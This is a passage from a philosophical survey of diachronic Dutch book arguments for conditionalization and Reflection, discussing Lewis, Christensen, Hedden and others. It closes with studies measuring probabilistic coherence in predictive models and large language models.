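|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, infection | +$0.20 | +$0.10 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| Positive test, no infection | −$0.80 | +$0.10 | +$0.60 | −$0.10 |
| Negative test | cancelled | −$0.10 | cancelled | −$0.10 |

The doctor's beliefs about the result don't appear in the table because they no longer matter.

No such repair is possible for Reflection. Rescorla proves that even when agent and bookie can both be certain of false evidence, no bookie can guarantee a profit from an agent who obeys the axioms and conditionalizes, whether or not that agent obeys Reflection. If the rain agent becomes certain that their new credence in rain is 0.5 and conditionalizes on this, their credence in rain is then 0.25. They are wrong about their own credence, but they will refuse the reserve bet, which is fair only at a credence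 of 0.5.

This also gives Rescorla an answer to Mahtani's case, in which the agent will know their own credence. A loss is sure in the relevant sense only if the agent can't see any way to avoid it. Someone who doubts that Hesperus is Phosphorus can't win a bet against it, because both are names for Venus, but from their point of view they might have won. Similarly, the rain agent can recognize that they might misjudge their own credence, even if they won't. The betting argument for Reflection could then work only against agents for whom such a mistake isn't a possibility, and Rescorla doubts that there are any.

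This is a rather indirect explanation of the LSQ case. The person who has taken the drug distrusts tomorrow's belief because the drug will cause it, but the bookie's plan fails because someone might be wrong about what that belief is.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, raise the further difficulty that people can learn their credences from how they bet. They describe an agent who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, but will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her credence in heads today is 0.5, but her expected credence tomorrow is 0.75, so she violates Reflection. After tails, she doesn't know that her credence is 0.5, because if she did, she could work out how the coin had landed.

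Suppose an agent prices a $1 ticket on heads at $0.50 today and knows she will do the same tomorrow if and only if the coin landed tails. A bookie buys one ticket from her today and, if her price is still $0.50 tomorrow, sells her two. She loses $0.50 whether the coin landed heads or tails. She could protect herself by noticing the price she is about to offer and inferring that the coin landed tails, but once she acts on that inference, she no longer violates Reflection.

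Zollman and Dorst find that a bookie can't exploit her if he has to fix every offer in advance, without learning from her behaviour. They also describe an agent who always knows her own credences but violates Reflection by abandoning an earlier certainty. A bookie can exploit this agent even under that restriction. Rescorla's way of separating the two arguments therefore works best for people whose actions don't reliably reveal their credences, and that may well describe most people.

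Even if Rescorla's defense works completely, it only protects Lewis's argument for conditionalization from being discredited by its association with Reflection. Rescorla leaves open whether Lewis's argument succeeds.

### Evidence that overlaps

In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow attacks Lewis's assumption that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, without mentioning LSQ or anything like it. The die example showed that conditionalizers can lose for certain when the evidence doesn't form a partition. Gallow argues that Lewis's argument therefore can't support conditionalization as a general rule at all, though one might instead conclude that it is sound but limited to cases with a partition.

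In his example, people wait to enter a room containing an object that is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. If the room is lit, they will see the object's colour but not its shape. If it is dark, they will feel its shape. Suppose three of them, Ana, Ben and Cleo, give each kind of object credence 1/3, and each hears a different true statement about what they will learn:

- Ana will learn either that it is green or that it is blue.
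- Ben will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical.
- Cleo will learn either that it is cubical or that it is spherical.

Ana's possible evidence forms a partition, and so does Cleo's, so they must both conditionalize to avoid exploitation. Ana's credence that the object is a green sphere should therefore rise to 1/2 if she learns that it is green, and so should Cleo's if she learns that it is spherical. Ben starts with the same credences. If the right response to evidence depends only on a person's earlier credences and what they learn, as conditionalization implies, he should respond to "green" as Ana does and to "spherical" as Cleo does. His credence in a green sphere will then rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever he learns. A bookie can buy a $1 ticket on a green sphere from him beforehand for about 33 cents and sell it back to him afterwards for 50 cents.

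So anyone who accepts conditionalization as a general rule must accept that Ben is both rational and exploitable. But Lewis's argument depends on the premise that rational agents aren't exploitable.

The natural reply is that Ben will notice whether the light is on. He will then learn either "the room is lit and the object is green" or "the room is dark and the object is spherical", which can't both be true, so his evidence forms a partition. According to Gallow, Lewis believed that an ideally rational agent's evidence always forms a partition. Gallow's argument therefore needs cases in which someone learns a fact without also learning that this is all they have learned. He thinks imprecise perception may provide such cases, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued. Another possible source is a natural experiment that a person hears about by chance, when they might easily have heard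 nothing. If such cases exist, exploitability can't be a general sign of irrationality, even for someone who thinks a person's beliefs at different times should fit together.

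## When one agent's beliefs at different times must fit together

Even if Lewis's bets avoid every problem with the bets for Reflection, they combine prices that the agent accepts on different days, just as the bets against Christensen's couple combine prices that two different people accept. So anyone who thinks Lewis's bets show that the agent is irrational has to explain why one person's beliefs on two days should fit together when a husband's and wife's beliefs need not.

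### Lewis's answer

Lewis (1999), in *Why conditionalize?*, offers an explanation, though not in reply to Christensen, whom he doesn't name. In an introduction added in 1997 to the 1972 handout, he dismisses the danger of meeting a real bookie, since anyone can refuse to do business with one. For him, the problem is that an exploitable agent has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". He considers this irrational whether or not it is risky.

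For the doctor waiting for a test result, the transaction is the conditional bet on infection, which the doctor prices at $0.80 today and will price at $0.60 after a positive test. But the doctor holds these two opinions at different times. Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, takes it as obvious that a person can rationally believe something at one time and its opposite at another. Contradictory opinions are clearly a fault only when someone holds both at once. If Lewis means to include opinions held on different days, he assumes what Christensen denies. Lewis's answer works better if the doctor already accepts 0.6 today as the right response to a positive test, but then Christensen also suspects an inconsistency.

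Lewis's argument for conditionalization concerns a "severely idealized, superhuman subject" who never mistakes the evidence and has already thought of every hypothesis. He didn't intend conditionalization as advice for ordinary people. If an ordinary person suddenly notices a much better hypothesis, Lewis thinks they would be wise to shift some belief to it, even with no new evidence to conditionalize on.

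He also concedes that the bookie must know which way the agent will deviate. If the doctor can't tell whether tomorrow's credence will be too high or too low, only a bookie who knows more than the doctor can reliably profit, and that doesn't show anything wrong with the doctor. Lewis replies that it is a different kind of irrationality not to be able to tell how one's beliefs would respond to a given experience. He gives no argument for this, and the bets can't provide one because they work only once the policy is known.

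### Judging the whole policy

Skyrms thinks Christensen and other critics became sceptical because they compared an agent's credences on two dates. Skyrms instead tests the agent's whole epistemic strategy for coherence, including the update policy. Credences on two dates can differ because evidence arrived in between, but the agent has the strategy from the start, and it covers every possible result. A bookie can exploit a bad strategy without knowing what the evidence will be, whereas a bookie who profits from any change of mind must know about the change in advance.

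This doesn't yet distinguish one person from two. Suppose the doctor will conditionalize, but everyone knows that a colleague will have credence 0.6 in infection after a positive test. A bookie could sell the doctor today's three tickets for $0.90 and, after a positive test, buy the last ticket from the colleague for $0.60. Together, the doctor's credences and the colleague's policy would guarantee the pair a loss of $0.10, but neither person need be irrational.

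The doctor can choose their own policy, but not the colleague's. Skyrms models this choice with an agent and a bettor who start with the same credences, where the bettor conditionalizes. If the agent does too, they always agree on prices and neither expects to profit from the other. Any other policy gives the bettor an expected profit at the agent's expense, so by the agent's present credences, conditionalizing is the best policy. This is a good reason to conditionalize for someone choosing a policy, but not for someone who merely predicts that a drug will change their beliefs.

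### Refusing the first bet

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher also objected that an agent who sees the loss coming will refuse to bet. Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) illustrates the objection with a person who violates Reflection. While sober, this person is certain that they can't drive safely after ten drinks, but they know that after ten drinks they would be certain they could. They think there is a 50% chance they will have ten drinks tonight.

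A bookie offers the agent a bet that wins 2 units if they get drunk and can't drive safely, loses 2 if they get drunk and can, and loses 1 if they don't get drunk. Taken alone, this bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the agent gets drunk, the bookie offers a second bet, which wins 1 if they can drive safely and loses 3 if they can't. The agent will then accept it, so they lose 1 unit in every case.

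According to Maher, the sober person can foresee all of this, so they will treat the first bet as a certain loss and turn it down. He compares the second bet to a tax. Someone with credence 0.5 in rain can reasonably refuse an even-money bet on it if they would have to pay tax on their winnings but couldn't deduct a loss. Maher finds Christensen's 1991 argument persuasive but thinks it unnecessary, because people who violate Reflection needn't accept the losing bets.

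Skyrms replies that Maher wrongly assumes that the bookie will leave if the doctor refuses to bet today. The bookie can instead return after a positive test and offer $0.60 for a $1 ticket on infection, which the doctor will then consider fair and accept. By the doctor's credences today, the ticket would be worth $0.80 after a positive test, so selling it would have an expected loss of $0.20. The chance of a positive test is 0.5, so refusing today has an expected loss of 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.10, the same as the loss from accepting.

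| Choice today | Positive test, infection (0.4) | Positive test, no infection (0.1) | Negative test (0.5) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Refuse | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | $0 | −$0.10 |

If the bookie adds a cent in the doctor's favour to every trade, accepting becomes better by three cents, because it involves three extra trades. A doctor who foresees everything will therefore choose the certain loss. The bookie also has a good reason to come back, because a bookie who started with the doctor's credences and conditionalized would value the ticket at $0.80 and gladly buy it for $0.60.

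Skyrms's reply assumes that the doctor can't prevent tomorrow's sale. On the same assumption, the drinker should accept the first bet too. If they refuse it and the bookie still offers the second bet when they are drunk, their expected loss, judged while sober, is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units. Accepting the first bet limits the loss to 1 unit. They are buying insurance against their own drunken betting, which seems sensible. Skyrms shows that foresight doesn't always prevent the loss, but someone can choose a certain loss without any fault in their present beliefs.

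Skyrms claims less for the argument than Lewis does. He denies that it shows people must have an update policy, and he doesn't think they should seek coherence no matter what. Maher had worried that requiring this could lead to crazy beliefs. For instance, Ulysses could make his later confidence fit conditionalization by becoming certain in advance that he will sail safely if he hears the Sirens. Skyrms sees no reason for Ulysses to do this, and points out that the change in belief would itself need justifying.

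Maher thinks the proper rule concerns what people do to their own beliefs. Under suitable conditions, he argues, it is irrational to bring about a shift in credence that violates Reflection, and conditionalization is a special case of this rule. Someone who expects to be drunk against their will doesn't violate the rule.

### Whether it matters that a belief is one's own

In 1991 Christensen left open whether something other than betting might show that a person's earlier and later beliefs should fit together. In 2000 he considered the most promising candidate, the idea that beliefs store what a person has learned. For example, he believes India has more people than the United States, but can't remember how he found out. If he dropped the belief, he would lose the benefit of evidence he once had. Conditional credences also store what a person has learned, which is why it usually makes sense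 to conditionalize.

This gives people no reason to keep a belief that reflects no learning. If Christensen believed out of wishful thinking that his unborn child was a girl, already believing it would not be a reason to keep believing it. Someone might reply that earlier beliefs still deserve some weight when there is no reason to distrust them. To test this reply, Christensen needs a case where a person has no reason to doubt any particular belief but might still reasonably change one.

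Christensen imagines a "belief-downloader", which scans the brains of its user and another person until it finds a question about fish on which they disagree, then replaces the user's belief with the other person's. The user doesn't know in advance which belief will change. Using the device on a professional ichthyologist would be sensible, but using it on someone who knows less than the user would be foolish. If the other person is exactly as well informed, Christensen thinks there is no reason either to use it or not to. But if consistency with one's earlier beliefs had even a little value in itself, that would be a reason not to use the device.

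Christensen concludes that people should give no special weight to their present opinions merely because those opinions are their own. He calls this the Principle of Epistemic Impartiality. Most people's beliefs stay fairly stable because their own beliefs are usually the only ones they have to work from.

Christensen admits that the example has a flaw. Someone who remembers holding the opposite belief yesterday has evidence against the new one, and erasing the memory would damage their knowledge of their own past. He thinks the intuition about fish survives this, but his case depends on that intuition. His case also concerns only the pursuit of truth, and people can have practical reasons not to change their minds. Someone escaping a burning building, for example, has an excellent practical reason not to reconsider the way out.

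Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) develops this impartiality into a general theory. A time slice is a person at one moment. On Hedden's view, what someone ought to believe at a given time depends directly only on their mental state at that time, and they should treat information about their own past or future beliefs just as they would information about other people's.

In one of Hedden's arguments against conditionalization, a teletransporter destroys a woman in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Conditionalization ties a person's new credences to that same person's old ones, so we would need to settle this dispute before we could say what rule the duplicates should follow. Hedden thinks that is absurd, because the duplicates' present evidence settles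 what they ought to believe. He would replace conditionalization with a rule that fits a person's credences to their present total evidence.

Hedden thinks diachronic Dutch book arguments beg the question. Everyone accepts that several people can bring about a bad result together without anyone being irrational, and the arguments assume that this is not true of one person's time slices. He compares the time slices to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each do what is best by their own lights and both end up worse off. If the bookie adds a cent to each trade, the doctor today prefers to buy the tickets whatever happens tomorrow, and the doctor tomorrow prefers to sell whatever happened today, though each would rather the other had refused.

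A theory like this needs to explain why it seems irrational to change one's mind for no reason. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without any new evidence. Physicists at a conference also disagree, but Hedden thinks they may all be rational because they have different evidence. Frank's evidence stays the same, so his beliefs should too. This explanation works only if a body of evidence permits just one set of credences. If it permits several, Frank could keep switching between them, and each of his time slices would still be rational.

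The theory also has trouble with people who lose evidence on purpose. If someone destroys an inconvenient letter and forgets what it said, their later beliefs may fit their remaining evidence perfectly. *Don't Stop Believing* describes the traditional view as requiring people to keep old certainties and conditionalize on new evidence. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that rules connecting different times govern processes, and that Hedden's objections don't apply to such rules. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, accepts that there may be such rules for reasoning, if they derive from more basic rules about single moments.

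### Shared aims and the ability to coordinate

Easwaran and Stern take a position between these views. They think beliefs need to fit together when the people or time slices that hold them share something they value and can coordinate to promote it. The time slices of one person usually meet both conditions and strangers usually meet neither, but there are exceptions in both directions.

Easwaran and Stern's main example returns to Christensen's couple. In the supermarket car park, nothing the couple are doing depends on the weather, so they can reasonably disagree about it. Inside, they are buying dinner. In this version, the wife expects sun and picks strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while the husband expects rain and picks a roast to eat by the fire. They pay for two meals and can eat only one. Easwaran and Stern think the couple should have coordinated their credences, because they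 wanted a pleasant dinner together and could easily have talked.

Agents without a shared aim face no such pressure. Two politicians from the same party should coordinate their forecasts if they will bet the party's fortunes on the stock market, but neither has a reason to coordinate with an opponent. A politician would also not be irrational to disagree with a wealthy supporter if the law forbade them to discuss strategy.

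A single person can fail to meet these conditions too. Someone who undergoes a religious conversion may no longer share their earlier self's aims, and someone who drank too much last night may be unable to remember what they learned then. On this account, conditionalization isn't a universal rule, but the doctor should normally follow it, because the doctor today and the doctor tomorrow want the same things for the patient and can communicate through memory.

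The dinner example shows that the couple should plan together, but it's less clear that they need the same opinion about rain. They could keep their separate credences and buy pasta, which is good in any weather. Easwaran and Stern reply that people who don't know what choices they will face must agree in advance on which risks are worth taking, and that such an agreement amounts to a shared set of credences. They acknowledge that one might call these "institutional credences", distinct from each person's private ones. Christensen could use that distinction to say that the private opinions were never at fault.

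The same dispute affects arguments for conditionalization that don't involve money. Accuracy arguments are based on how close credences are to the truth. The most common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Some of these arguments add up an agent's scores at different times and show that an agent who plans not to conditionalize could have adopted a plan with a lower total.

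Easwaran and Stern point out that the couple analogy works here too. In Christensen's original example, the husband's credence in rain is 0.25 and the wife's is 0.5. If both moved to 0.375, their total score would improve whatever the weather:

| | Separate credences | Both at 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.8125 | 0.78125 |
| No rain | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 | 0.28125 |

If this doesn't oblige the couple to agree, we need some reason why a person's total across different days should oblige them to conditionalize. Easwaran and Stern find that reason in a shared interest in accuracy, which colleagues on a research project may also have. Other accuracy arguments support only a requirement to plan today to conditionalize. Because these arguments concern a person at a single time, the analogy with the couple doesn't threaten them, but they also don't show that the person must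 carry out the plan tomorrow.

### Losing resources and believing irrationally

In his 1991 paper, Christensen remarked that a practical reading of the betting argument might support consistency between spouses. Darrell Rowbottom, whom Easwaran and Stern quote, thinks it does. He discusses large investments with his wife before making them, and finds it odd to call a couple rational if they keep losing joint funds that a conversation would save. Christensen can agree that such a couple should talk. A bank whose two traders quote different prices to the same client will lose money and should fix the discrepancy, even if each trader's opinion is reasonable.

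The difference matters for arguments that any agent, human or artificial, should be coherent because an incoherent one will lose resources. Such an argument requires an agent to whom the resources belong. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses Hedden's view to question the requirement that an agent's choices at different times should fit a single plan. He also applies it to updateless decision theory, on which agents follow the policy they would have chosen before receiving their evidence. If a person at different times isn't a unified decision-maker, then the whole series of time slices can lose resources without any one of them having failed.

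Researchers can measure a statistical model's incoherence and its practical effects without deciding whether the model is irrational. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, call a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after new data, weighted by the probability it assigns to each possible result. This condition is closer to Reflection than to Lewis's rule, although a model that conditionalizes exactly always satisfies it.

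The doctor fails this test. Suppose the doctor's credence in infection would be 0.1 after a negative test, as conditionalization requires. The doctor's credence today is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, but the doctor's average credence after the test will be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Building on Lewis's bets, Reason and colleagues calculate that if the agent's liability is limited, a gap of *D* between two such predictions lets a bookie take at most *D*/(1 + *D*) of the agent's initial wealth for certain. For a gap of 0.1, the maximum is about 9%.

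To score a model for incoherence, the researchers update it repeatedly on data drawn from its own predictions. They then divide the square of the average shift in its predictions by how much the individual shifts vary around that average. A coherent model scores zero because its shifts cancel out. On eight datasets, models that conditionalize exactly had scores indistinguishable from zero, while BART, a method that combines many decision trees, had a median score of 0.71. A version of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, was the most accurate model on seven of the eight datasets. But on every classification dataset, it was at least about ten times as incoherent as a generally less accurate alternative.

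The researchers also tested whether incoherence changes decisions. They used two formulas for choosing which data to collect next, which always agree if the model is coherent. For eight approximate models in 1,000 simulated environments, the formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. More incoherent models generally had more distorted rankings of the options. But the harm from a disagreement depended on the model's accuracy and was unrelated to its incoherence score. A model that conditionalizes perfectly can still predict badly if its assumptions are false.

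In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested large language models with synchronic Dutch books. They asked for probabilities of related events, either together in one chat or each in a separate chat, and checked whether the answers broke the probability axioms. In separate tests of updating, they found that models without explicit reasoning violated Bayes' rule, while modern reasoning models could calculate the correct new probabilities exactly in some tasks. The separate chats raise Christensen's question again, because a bookie could exploit differences between them even if the answers within each chat were coherent. The chats can't share information, so on Easwaran and Stern's account the model would be under no rational pressure to make its answers agree across them.
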